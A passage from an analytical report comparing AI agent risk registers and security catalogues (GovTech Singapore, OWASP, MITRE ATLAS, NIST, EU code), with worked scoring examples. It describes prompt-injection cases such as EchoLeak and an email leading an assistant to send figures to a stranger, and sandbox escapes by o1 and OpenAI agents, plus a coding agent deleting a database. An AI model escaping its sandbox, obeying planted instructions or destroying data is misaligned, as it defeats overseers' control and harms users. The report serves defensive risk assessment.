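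Some controls also seem to have slipped into the wrong row, both in the paper and in LatticeFlow's copy.

| Control | Where it appears | Where it seems to belong |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents only the permissions they need | RISK-014: runaway behaviour | RISK-015: excessive permissions |
| Filter web content before adding it to a prompt | RISK-033: leaked payment credentials | RISK-034: injection through websites |
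| Limit computer use to trusted resources | RISK-035: unreliable websites | RISK-036: injection through computer use |
| Scan outside files for threats | RISK-043: exposure of sensitive data | RISK-044: injection through files |

The paper's main text and GovTech's guide for developers both pair web filtering with injection through websites, which supports this reading. The mistakes could matter in practice, because the two controls beside RISK-044 would do nothing about the email sent to Priya, and a team whose agent makes no payments might never see the control for filtering web pages.

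### Scoring the Researcher agent

One of the two imaginary agents, Researcher, takes a question, plans how to answer it, searches the web and writes a report. Its team scores the impact and likelihood of each risk separately, from 1 to 5. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* defines the scores as follows and invites organisations to adjust them.

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
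| 5 | Loss above $1 million, or major irreversible harm to people | Almost certain, and needs only basic access |
| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm | Likely, with commonly available tools |
| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm | Possible, under specific but achievable conditions |
| 2 | Loss below $10,000, and no harm to people | Unlikely, and may need inside knowledge or unusual skill |
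| 1 | Almost no consequences | Rare, and may need several undiscovered flaws or extraordinary resources |

Khoo and colleagues rate prompt injection through websites 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could cause harm beyond the system itself and damage the company's reputation. They rate it 5 for likelihood, because attackers have used it in real cases and need no access to the system.

The company then applies its thresholds. If I is impact and L is likelihood, a risk is relevant when

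I ≥ 3 and L ≥ 4.

RISK-034 is relevant because it scores 4 and 5, so the team must address it with controls. According to the paper's main text, 38 of the register's risks apply to Researcher and 10 are relevant. Those 10 lead to 17 controls.

The scores are ordered categories rather than measurements. GovTech's guide for developers shows them as products, such as 4 × 5. A risk scored 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood has the same product as one scored 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, but on GovTech's scale the second could cost ten times as much. Separate thresholds for impact and likelihood avoid this problem, but they would lead Researcher's company to ignore a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3.

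GovTech's sample rule for cautious organisations, such as governments and hospitals, deals with this by keeping every risk with an impact of 4 or more, however unlikely. It also keeps risks that score at least 3 on both scales. The rule covers 13 of the 25 possible pairs of scores, compared with 6 under the rule for Researcher.

### Mistakes in the worked example

The main text names the ten relevant risks, but only three of them match the paper's own appendix, which scores Researcher entry by entry.

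| Entries named in the main text | What the appendices show |
|---|---|
| RISK-003, RISK-034, RISK-035 | Relevant |
| RISK-009, RISK-017 | Scored, but not relevant |
| RISK-023, RISK-036, RISK-038 | They concern capabilities that Researcher does not have |
| RISK-053, RISK-054 | They do not exist, because the register ends at RISK-046 |

The appendix marks nine risks as relevant: the three shared ones, poor checking of tool inputs, errors that spread between agents, and four kinds of bad output, such as invented facts. It scores one risk twice and leaves out the risk of runaway agent behaviour, which applies to every agent.

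The totals don't match either. The entries for Researcher's components, design and capabilities add up to 28 applicable risks, not the stated 38. The entries for the other example, Vibe Coder, add up to 37, but the main text gives 48, which is more than the whole register contains.

An earlier version of the register would explain most of this. Suppose b is the number of baseline risks, which apply to every agent, and c is the number that come from Researcher's capabilities. Khoo and colleagues write that Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks, so

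b + c = 38 and b + 2c = 48,

which gives c = 10 and b = 28. The printed register does contain ten capability risks for Researcher, but only 18 baseline risks. The main text was therefore probably written for a version with about ten more baseline entries, which would also account for numbers as high as 054.

The 2026 conference version by Khoo and colleagues repeats the figures but omits the appendices, and refers readers to GovTech Singapore's website for the register. In February 2026, the *Interactive Risk Register* there listed 46 risks and 88 controls, so readers would not find RISK-053 or RISK-054 in it.

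The appendix is the better guide to what Researcher's team should do, because it gives a reason for every score. Its nine relevant risks also lead to exactly 17 controls in LatticeFlow's copy. Injection through websites scores 4 and 5 in both parts of the paper, so the mistakes don't affect that result.

The thresholds matter very little in this example. Lowering the likelihood threshold from 4 to 3 would add nothing to the nine, and neither would applying GovTech's rule for cautious organisations. The outcome depends on the scoring, which rests on the team's judgement.

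### Vibe Coder

Vibe Coder builds simple web apps for people who cannot program. It writes the code, runs it, shows the user a preview and puts the finished app in a staging environment, where people test software before release. Unlike Researcher, it can choose between tools, run code, manage files and change system settings.

Khoo and colleagues score the risk that Vibe Coder deletes files or database tables at 3 for impact, because the apps are only in staging. They score it at 4 for likelihood, citing a 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent wiped a customer's database. Both scores meet the threshold of 3 set by Vibe Coder's company, so the risk is relevant.

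The paper counts 25 of 48 risks as relevant for Vibe Coder, compared with 10 of 38 for Researcher. Part of the difference comes from Vibe Coder's extra capabilities and part from its company's lower likelihood threshold. The paper does not publish the full scores, so readers cannot separate the two effects.

### The missing entry for sandbox escape

An agent that runs its own code, as Vibe Coder does, depends on its sandbox, but none of the 46 risks describes code or an agent escaping from a sandbox.

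RISK-016, unauthorised privilege escalation, comes closest to covering sandbox escape. It covers an agent that gains permissions beyond those it was given, whether through a wrong setting, an attack or unexpected behaviour. Many escapes would fit that description. The entry lists two controls, which are to give each agent its own identity and to collect logs in one place. These would help investigators work out which agent had escaped but would do little to prevent the escape.

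The register lists isolation as a control but does not list its failure as a risk. The main example is a Level 0 control that requires teams to run agents' code in an isolated environment with no network access by default. It is listed beside RISK-039, which covers poor or ineffective code. The control for tool poisoning also uses a sandbox, but only to test new tools before use.

GovTech's guidance for the main control, reproduced by LatticeFlow, allows a Docker container, a virtual machine or another dedicated sandbox. A team could therefore comply while using a container with an exposed control interface, the mistake that let o1 escape in 2024. The guidance also allows connections to "known-safe endpoints such as internal APIs", meaning approved services inside the organisation, but OpenAI's agents reached the internet in 2026 by breaking into a service of this kind.

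Leaving out the possibility that a control fails can distort the scores in other rows. In the Researcher example, tool poisoning scores only 2 for impact because each request runs in an isolated container. That score is reasonable if the container holds, but the register has no row for container failure, so nobody has to score that risk, check the container's settings or take responsibility for its updates. If several rows have low scores because of the same container, one escape would make all those scores wrong.

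Similarly, Researcher scores only 1 for likelihood on RISK-009 because it already uses delimiters. The impact score of 2 is below the threshold, so the risk would be irrelevant even without them. But in an agent with more at stake, delimiters could lower the likelihood score enough to make the risk irrelevant. Teams have to adopt controls only for relevant risks, so that team would then have no formal reason to keep the delimiters. Quinn and colleagues' distinction between inherent and current risk would help. If the team also recorded a score without delimiters, readers could see how much the current score depended on them.

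Sandbox escape is serious and well documented enough to deserve its own row. By GovTech's own test it could have had one from the start, since OpenAI had published the o1 case in 2024. GovTech could reply that a register with a row for the failure of every control would never end. Khoo and colleagues do tell teams assessing residual risk to look for weaknesses in their controls and for dangers that arise when capabilities combine. But teams reach that step only for risks they have already found relevant, and they have to think of the weaknesses themselves.

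GovTech Singapore tells organisations that the baseline register should cover most general risks and that they can begin without adapting it. Any organisation that follows this advice will have the same gap in its own register.

### What an escape entry could look like

The entry below follows GovTech's format and assumes that Vibe Coder runs code in an ordinary container.

| Field | Illustrative entry (the author's own, not GovTech's) |
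|---|---|
| Risk | Code or an agent reaches a file, network or system that its sandbox should have blocked |
| Element | Code execution |
| Failure mode | Any of the three: the agent looks for a way out, an outsider supplies malicious code, or the sandbox malfunctions |
| Hazard | Harm to data, applications, networks and access controls |
| Evidence | The o1 case, SandboxEscapeBench and the OpenAI incident of July 2026 |
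| Impact | 4/5: the code could reach credentials and other customers' apps |
| Likelihood | 3/5: one wrong setting or missed update could be enough |
| Controls | Use a small virtual machine; keep credentials outside it; test its settings and every approved service; install updates quickly; pause the agent if an alert suggests an escape |
| Residual risk | Impact 3/5, likelihood 2/5: undiscovered flaws and misuse of approved services remain |

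The likelihood scores are the least certain part. SandboxEscapeBench tests whether models can escape a sandbox when told to, but nobody has measured how often a coding agent escapes during ordinary work.

GovTech's scale may also be out of date in giving a likelihood of 1 to events that need several undiscovered flaws, on the assumption that these are rare. GPT-5.6-Cyber used three such flaws to escape from a virtual machine. That was a single test, but it is a good reason not to give even a well-built sandbox the lowest likelihood score.

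With an initial score of 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood, the risk would be relevant for Vibe Coder. Researcher's company would drop it because the company's likelihood threshold is 4. A cautious organisation following GovTech's rule would keep the risk because of its impact score alone.

### Rescoring prompt injection

Suppose Priya's company uses Researcher's thresholds to score RISK-044 for her email assistant. The scores below are also invented, and each row adds a control to those in the rows above.

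| Controls in place | Impact | Likelihood | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| A detector tested only on fixed attacks | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| The assistant can send mail only to colleagues | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| The assistant cannot open shared documents | 2 | 4 | No |

The detector lowers likelihood by only one point because it will stop careless attackers but may not stop one who has practised against it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, for example, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 71% of adaptive ones. A team that had seen only the result for fixed attacks might have scored the likelihood at 1 and dropped the risk from its list.

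The two limits on permissions lower impact but not likelihood, because the model is still just as easy to deceive. By the last row, a successful attacker can do little more than mislead Priya or pass a private email to one of her colleagues. The limits also make the assistant less useful, which the scores do not measure.

GovTech limited permissions in this way when it introduced coding assistants in the Singapore government. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the first phase covered only GovTech's own staff and low-risk systems, with no external tools. This limited the possible damage while GovTech tested the assistants against attacks and built central logging and a safe way to connect approved tools.

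### Residual risk in a real GovTech system

GovTech has also published an assessment of the Agentic Fact Checker, a system its staff built. Six agents divide the work of breaking a text into claims, searching the web and an internal knowledge base, and judging the evidence. The assessment uses an earlier version of the register.

GovTech's developers assessed 35 risks and kept six, four of which concern prompt injection. Injection through websites scored 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, and injection through files scored 4 on both. The main danger is that a planted page could make the system approve a false claim. The agents can only read the databases, so an attacker could not use them to delete anything.

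To guard against injection through websites, the developers chose an injection detector, a filter for web content and a search service that returns structured results. They still record "sophisticated prompt injection" as a residual risk, because a carefully written page could get past these controls and completely compromise the check of a particular claim. They plan to monitor the system's outputs and its calls to other services, and to flag unusual activity.

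The developers acknowledge the limits of their controls but do not score the residual risk, so a manager cannot tell how much the controls reduced the risk or compare what remains with the risk from another agent. GovTech offers no standard template for assessing residual risk because the answer depends so much on the system. Monitoring is also a weak response to this attack, since a false verdict on one claim may not look unusual.

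Foo, Khoo and Lee's *ARCvisor* describes a tool GovTech has since built to make such assessments faster. A language model reads a description of an agent, or its code, and proposes the agent's capabilities and scores. A person corrects the proposals, marks which controls are in place and describes the residual risks. In a small internal trial, users rated the tool's accuracy 4.4 out of 5, and all reported finishing in less than half the usual time.

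One user found that ARCvisor had missed a capability. Such an omission is more serious than a slightly wrong score because the tool uses capabilities to select risks, so the assessment could leave out everything linked to the missed capability. The tool also cannot suggest an entry for sandbox escape if the register it uses has none.

### Other ways to find risks

A register starts with known failures. Testing an agent can reveal new ones, and an early method, ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), did this without connecting the agent to real tools. A language model simulates the tools, so if the agent asks to delete a file or send a payment, the model writes a plausible result. Testers can therefore try dangerous situations without building working software for each one.

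Khoo and colleagues note that such tests miss risks unrelated to tools. The tests also reveal little about sandbox escape, because a computer simulated by a model has no real kernel to attack or control interface left open by mistake. An attempted escape would succeed only if the model's output showed it succeeding. AgentDojo, from the same year, runs its simulated tools as ordinary code, and SandboxEscapeBench uses real containers.

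Singapore has also tried agents on realistic work. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes a trial that the agency, GovTech and Singapore's media regulator ran with Google for about four months from August 2025. They called it a sandbox, which in policy means a supervised trial of new technology, not an isolated computing environment. It covered agents that operate a computer through its screen, in three uses with different levels of risk, including automated quality testing.

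In another exercise, the testers gave an agent more personal information than an application form required, to see whether it would leave out the rest. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the agent often entered some of the unnecessary details and only occasionally asked a person first. This happened without an attacker planting anything. RISK-037 in GovTech's register covers agents that disclose sensitive data while using a computer. The trial adds evidence for that risk's likelihood score, from an agent doing the kind of task it would do in everyday use.

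## How public catalogues classify and rank the two threats

A risk register describes particular systems. Even GovTech's ready-made register leaves the scoring to each team, because the team knows what its agent can reach. A public catalogue names and explains threats for everyone, so it cannot score their likelihood or impact for one company. Its entry for prompt injection would be the same whether Priya's assistant could email anyone or only her colleagues.

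Catalogues still influence which threats a register includes. A team that starts from a published list of ten threats will probably give each one a row, and will add others only if somebody thinks of them.

Two widely used catalogues are top-ten lists of security risks published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. One covers applications built on language models and the other covers agents.

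### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. Earlier editions relied on the judgement of people who build, attack and defend these applications. For the new edition, according to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project leaders also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. They built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail to classify.

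The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders wanted the data to change an entry's rank when it differed widely from the vote, but they did not want one year of noisy data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the new order and the changes from 2025.

| 2026 rank | Entry | Meaning | 2025 rank |
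|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or searches | 4 |
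| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use too much computing power or money | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or software act on a false answer | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts the system prompt or other hidden text | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document search that supplies the model has flaws | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

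Improper output handling fell to last place even though its scope grew, so a lower rank does not mean that a risk has shrunk. The category now covers software that automatically requests web addresses in a model's answer, which is how the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot got data out of the targeted company.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

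Missing the top ten does not have to mean that injection incidents were rare. If each incident went into one category, at least ten other categories had as many incidents as injection or more. With n injection incidents,

11n ≤ 6,639, so n ≤ 603.

Injection could therefore account for up to 603 incidents, or 9% of the total, and still rank eleventh. The project could not sort 1,075 records, which is more than that limit, so they might have changed the result if they had contained more detail.

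The final ranking also cannot be a simple average of positions. First place in the vote and eleventh place in the incident data would give injection an average of

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Invicti reports that the vote and the data agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it placed second in both, its average position would be 2, and it would have ranked above injection. The calculation must therefore have used more than positions, such as the size of injection's lead in the vote.

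Excessive agency had support from both sources and rose three places, more than any other entry except unbounded consumption, which rose four. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Constantin (2026) summarises the remedies proposed by project co-leader Steve Wilson, including giving agents read-only tools and the user's own limited permissions, placing a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

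Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes this approach. He told ReversingLabs that an agent behaves differently on every run, so nobody can approve all its behaviour in advance, and that companies should invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting them. The two approaches are compatible, but detection is a poor substitute for limits when the harm is immediate, because an alert cannot recover the sales figures once Priya's assistant has emailed them to a stranger.

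### Why injection might be scarce in the incident data

OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to stop injections. According to Invicti, the 2026 document calls this a "defense effect" and concludes that the public count understates the danger.

That is one possibility among several, because an attack has to pass through a series of steps before it becomes an entry in the count:

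recorded injections = attempts × success rate × share reported × share filed as injection

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts and 1% succeed. If victims report 10% of the successes and the database files half of those reports under injection, it will hold 50 records. It would also hold 50 records if attackers made 500 attempts, 20% succeeded, victims reported half of the successes, and the database filed every report correctly. The same count can therefore come from many attacks that defences mostly stop or from a few attacks against poor defences.

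OWASP's explanation concerns the success rate. Recent tests give it some support, since the newest models resisted most ordinary injections. But automated attackers have beaten many of the same kinds of defence, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, either defences outside the model must be stopping many attacks, or few capable attackers are trying.

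Defensive work can also add records, because vulnerability databases list flaws that researchers find, whether or not attackers have used them. Aim Security's discovery of EchoLeak produced an entry even though Microsoft knew of no affected customer. A company that searches hard for injection flaws could therefore raise the public count while reducing the number of real attacks.

Another problem with using the defence effect to justify the ranking is that no incident count could then lower injection's rank. A high count would be taken as evidence that injection is dangerous, and a low count as evidence that companies are fighting a dangerous threat. The explanation needs separate evidence that defences are stopping serious attacks.

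### Unreported attacks

Under-reporting would lower the count even if many attacks succeeded. Lee and colleagues found that many successful attacks leave no sign in the agent's reply, and victims cannot report an injection they do not notice. A company that does notice may have no duty to publish what happened. If the company's own choice of permissions caused the incident, a vulnerability database may have no product flaw to list.

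European law now requires some reports, but it leaves much of this gap open. Constantin explains that since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The law covers products rather than how a company deploys an agent, so it might not require a report if Priya's employer had connected an otherwise sound assistant to too many tools.

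These rules also began after OWASP published its ranking. They may improve later records, but only if researchers can see enough of the reports to identify the cause. A confidential warning to a response team does not automatically become a public incident record.

### Filing an attack by its result

A database can record a successful injection under another category. EchoLeak began with an injection, used a weakness in how software handled the model's answer, and disclosed confidential information, so it could fit three entries in OWASP's 2026 list. If someone classified it by its harm, as sensitive information disclosure, the injection count would not increase.

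OWASP's list is structured so that some incidents are likely to fit more than one category. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the risks in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system, the middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre contains the final effects. One attack can pass through all three. Counting it in only one category omits the other risks involved, while counting it in every relevant category would push the category totals above the number of incidents.

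The same problem affects comparisons with misinformation. People can often spot a false answer without knowing why the model produced it, but an investigator may need the full context and a record of every tool call to establish that planted text caused a data leak. Some incidents that a database files under misinformation might also have begun with an injection, such as a poisoned web page that made the model give bad advice.

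### Whether practitioners overrate the danger

Prompt injection may also be less common than security specialists fear. Most injections that researchers found on public web pages were crude. Criminals may prefer to use stolen passwords or ordinary software flaws, which are familiar and work on more targets.

The vote reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, according to Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs. It does not independently measure attacks. Some practitioners also have a commercial interest in the subject. Constantin notes that Wilson, for example, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. The ranking may still be right, but agreement among practitioners cannot settle whether they overrate the threat.

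A rare threat can still deserve a high priority if each incident does severe damage. Incident counts don't reflect this, because each incident counts once regardless of the damage. An injection that steals a customer database counts the same as a chatbot's wrong answer about opening hours.

### Data that would separate the explanations

OWASP could reclassify its 6,639 incidents, recording how each one began separately from the harm that followed. If prompt injection caused many of the disclosures and harmful tool calls, its low rank would partly reflect how the incidents were classified. Two people could independently classify a sample to check how often the software missed the cause.

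Companies could then publish the number of attempted injections per million agent sessions, how many succeeded and what defences were in place. If OWASP's explanation is right, serious attempts should be common and more of them should succeed at poorly protected companies. If practitioners overrate the danger, serious attempts should be rare even at those companies. The figures would need to exclude harmless pranks and repeated copies of one attack, or a single automated campaign could make the threat look much more common than it is.

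To estimate under-reporting, investigators could review a random sample of agents' records, including sessions nobody had complained about. The sample would have to cover many organisations, because companies that agree to take part may have better security than the rest. Researchers could also run decoy agents with false data and deliberately weak defences. These would show whether attackers are trying to steal data, but not how often they target a company that has something valuable.

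Until someone collects these figures, OWASP's incident data is weak evidence about how often injections succeed. Filing incidents by their result and under-reporting are at least as plausible explanations for a low count as strong defences, and all three may contribute. The attacks that researchers have demonstrated and the permissions that agents now have are stronger evidence that injection is a serious threat.

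### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP released its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, OWASP's language-model list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor that can use tools, keep memories and affect other systems. An email assistant needs both lists because it is an ordinary application in some respects and an agent in others.

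*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes contributions from hundreds of people and a review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute and several technology companies. It does not describe an incident weighting like the one OWASP used in 2026. The table combines its examples with the short definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025).

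| Code | Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objective or decisions | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, expands or leaks its access | Leaked credentials |
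| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An unsafe outside tool, prompt, plugin or agent changes behaviour or exposes data | An attack through a GitHub connection |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Unsafe code or commands run without proper isolation or review | AutoGPT, an early agent |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False or malicious stored text affects later behaviour | An attack on Gemini's memory |
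| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An agent accepts a false or malicious message as genuine | No named case |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through connected systems | No named case |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | Misplaced trust leads a person to approve harm | No named case |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts harmfully while appearing legitimate | Replit's coding agent |

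Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the risks "the lived experience" of early users, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. EchoLeak, for example, has no known victim. A demonstrated attack is good evidence that a system is vulnerable, but not that criminals have used the attack to harm people.

Prompt injection falls mainly under ASI01, which is named for what happens to the agent rather than for the attacker's method. Other entries cover injections that arrive through a poisoned tool, a saved memory or another agent. The attack on Priya's assistant could fall under both ASI01, because the email changed the assistant's goal, and ASI02, because the assistant used its mail tool to send the figures.

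Some deception does not change the agent's goal. If an attacker alters the account number on a bill, the agent still tries to pay the bill as its user asked. ASI02 fits this case better than "goal hijack" because the false input causes the agent to misuse a legitimate payment tool. A team that reads "goal hijack" too narrowly could therefore check only for new instructions and miss false details.

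The 2026 language-model list also gives agents more attention in its prompt injection entry. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) reproduces an example in which an outsider writes text in a support ticket or public issue tracker. An employee's agent later reads that text and uses the employee's permissions to copy private code or data. The attacker needs permission to write a ticket, but the damage depends on what the employee's agent can access.

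### The entry for code execution and sandbox escape

ASI05, unexpected code execution, is the closest match for a sandbox escape. It covers code that runs where nobody intended, or without the isolation that should contain it, whether the code comes from an attacker's prompt, a model's mistake or unsafe data loading.

Zealynx, a security company, distinguishes ASI05 (unexpected execution) from nearby entries. Supply-chain attacks concern who supplied a tool and ASI05 concerns what runs when the agent uses it, so a malicious connector can fall under both. Zealynx would choose ASI02 if an agent misuses a tool that openly lets it run commands, and ASI05 if a supposedly read-only tool provides a way out of the sandbox.

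This distinction works well for the malicious repository that could escape Codex's JavaScript environment. The repository is an unsafe outside component, and its code runs with permissions that the sandbox should have withheld. A register could record this as one attack linked to both ASI04 and ASI05 instead of counting two losses.

OpenAI's o1 model's use of an exposed Docker interface in 2024 is harder to classify. Nobody planted an instruction, but the agent found a way to run commands that its testers had not meant to provide. TechRepublic's definition of ASI05 would cover this because isolation was inadequate. The shorter definition in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* refers to "crafted prompts or poisoned inputs", which o1 did not receive, so a team using it could put such a case in another category.

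The o1 case could also be recorded under ASI10, rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include misalignment and self-directed action in that entry, so it does not require an outside attacker. But o1 was trying to complete the exercise its testers had set, and it did not have to be malicious to use an open interface. Calling it a rogue agent would draw attention to its motives, when the most immediate fix was to close that interface.

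### MITRE and NIST

The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It lists prompt injection as a technique, with direct and indirect forms. Its structure suits investigators because they can record the steps of an attack in order rather than choose one category for the whole event.

MITRE's ATLAS has a separate technique for sandbox escape, *Escape to Host*, in which an adversary breaks out of a container or virtual machine to reach the computer underneath. One suggested route is to change an agent's settings so that it no longer asks for confirmation or applies its safety features. The entry is more specific than OWASP's ASI05, but it still assumes that an adversary is responsible.

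The page belongs to D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. D3FEND links attacks to defences through digital artifacts, which are files, processes and other objects, but the page does not yet connect the technique to any of them. A team can use the page to identify the threat but will need other guidance to choose its controls.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates direct from indirect injection and relates attacks to goals such as violating privacy or disrupting a service. NIST's guidance on testing agents uses the name "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that causes harmful actions. The taxonomy covers adversarial machine learning, so it has no class for an agent that leaves its sandbox without an attacker's involvement.

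OWASP ranks ten broad risks, while ATLAS and NIST mainly describe techniques and do not rank them by danger, so direct comparisons of rank are misleading. An attack can be first on OWASP's list without being more important than every technique in ATLAS.

### Singapore and NVIDIA

The security addendum for agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency asks teams to map an agent's workflow and look for risks along it. The map can help identify injection risks by showing where an outsider's text enters and which sensitive tool it might influence. To cover escape, the map also has to include the services around the sandbox, such as a package service that the agent can use to reach another network.

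NVIDIA's safety and security framework for agentic systems draws heavily on OWASP's earlier guide to agent threats, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues. Yet NVIDIA's risk table lists prompt injection as low-impact, while OWASP ranks it first. The two positions may be compatible, because OWASP's ranking does not measure the damage from one successful attack.

A low impact rating would be reasonable for an injection that only changes a chatbot's tone. The same attack on an agent with access to payments and private files could be disastrous. A company that copied NVIDIA's label into its own register without considering the agent's permissions would make the same mistake as one that scored prompt injection 5 out of 5 because OWASP ranks it first.

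The 2026 OWASP list provides a better way to use several catalogues together. SC Media reports the same revised categories, and Invicti says an appendix links all ten entries to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and a NIST risk framework. A risk register could record these links beside its own description of an attack, but the attack's likelihood and impact would still depend on the company's system.

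### The names side by side

The comparison below also includes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide for developers. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, so it treats a sandbox escape as a possible danger from the model rather than a fault in one company's application.

| Catalogue | Threat | Its name or closest entry | Assumed cause | Main control |
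|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP language-model list | Injection | Prompt injection | Instructions and untrusted data share the model's context | Limit what a deceived model can do |
| OWASP language-model list | Escape | Excessive agency, a partial match | Too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy | Remove tools and narrow permissions |
| OWASP agent list | Injection | Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's decisions | Validate inputs and enforce least privilege |
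| OWASP agent list | Escape | Unexpected code execution | Unsafe code runs without proper isolation or review | Isolate and review code |
| MITRE ATLAS | Injection | LLM prompt injection | An adversary supplies or plants instructions | Guardrails and model training |
| MITRE ATLAS | Escape | Escape to host | An adversary breaks out of a container or virtual machine | Strong isolation |
| NIST taxonomy | Injection | Direct prompting or indirect prompt injection | An adversary controls the prompt or material the model reads | Filters, training and restricted access |
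| NIST taxonomy | Escape | No separate class | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU code | Injection | No separate systemic risk | An attack may contribute to another risk | Test safeguards against attacks |
| EU code | Escape | Loss of control, a partial match | A model acts outside reliable human direction | Test the model and apply safety and security measures |

The table shows why teams should not treat these names as equivalent. Excessive agency can make an escape more damaging, but an agent with modest permissions can still exploit a faulty sandbox. Loss of control is broader than escape, because a model could resist correction without leaving its assigned computer.

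### An escape with no attacker

The EU code, published in 2025, names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess if they follow its safety chapter. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, change or shut down a model. Possible causes include misaligned goals, deception and a model copying itself. A container escape may be evidence of this risk, but it does not by itself mean people can no longer stop the model.

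AI developers take a similar approach in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as areas for further research. Google DeepMind's framework from that year covers whether a model could reason its way around human control. Both frameworks are meant to identify dangerous abilities before they cause severe harm, so an escape matters mainly as part of a larger failure of control.

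Security lists focus more on how a system was breached. A reviewer using ASI05 would ask how the code got past its isolation, while one using ATLAS would look for the adversary's technique. Reviewers can find a missing update or an exposed interface this way, but they may give less attention to why an agent kept looking for a way out when its task did not require one.

Suppose an agent cannot finish a coding task, finds a flaw in an approved package service and uses it to reach the internet. No attacker has sent it instructions. Staff can still shut it down, and it has not copied itself or tried to gain lasting power. A safety team might decide that the incident does not meet the threshold for loss of control. A security team might record a flaw in the package service, fix it and close the case.

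Each decision would be reasonable within its own category, but neither would address the agent's willingness to cross the boundary, so it might try another route next time. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 began in much the same way, and messages between agents then helped other agents join.

The existing catalogues cover parts of the case in separate entries. ASI10 covers self-directed agents, ASI05 covers weak isolation, and the EU code addresses cyber attacks involving a model. This can leave different teams responsible for the agent, the sandbox and incident response. If one register row covered the whole event, a single owner could require the security team to close the escape route and the model team to investigate why the agent took it.
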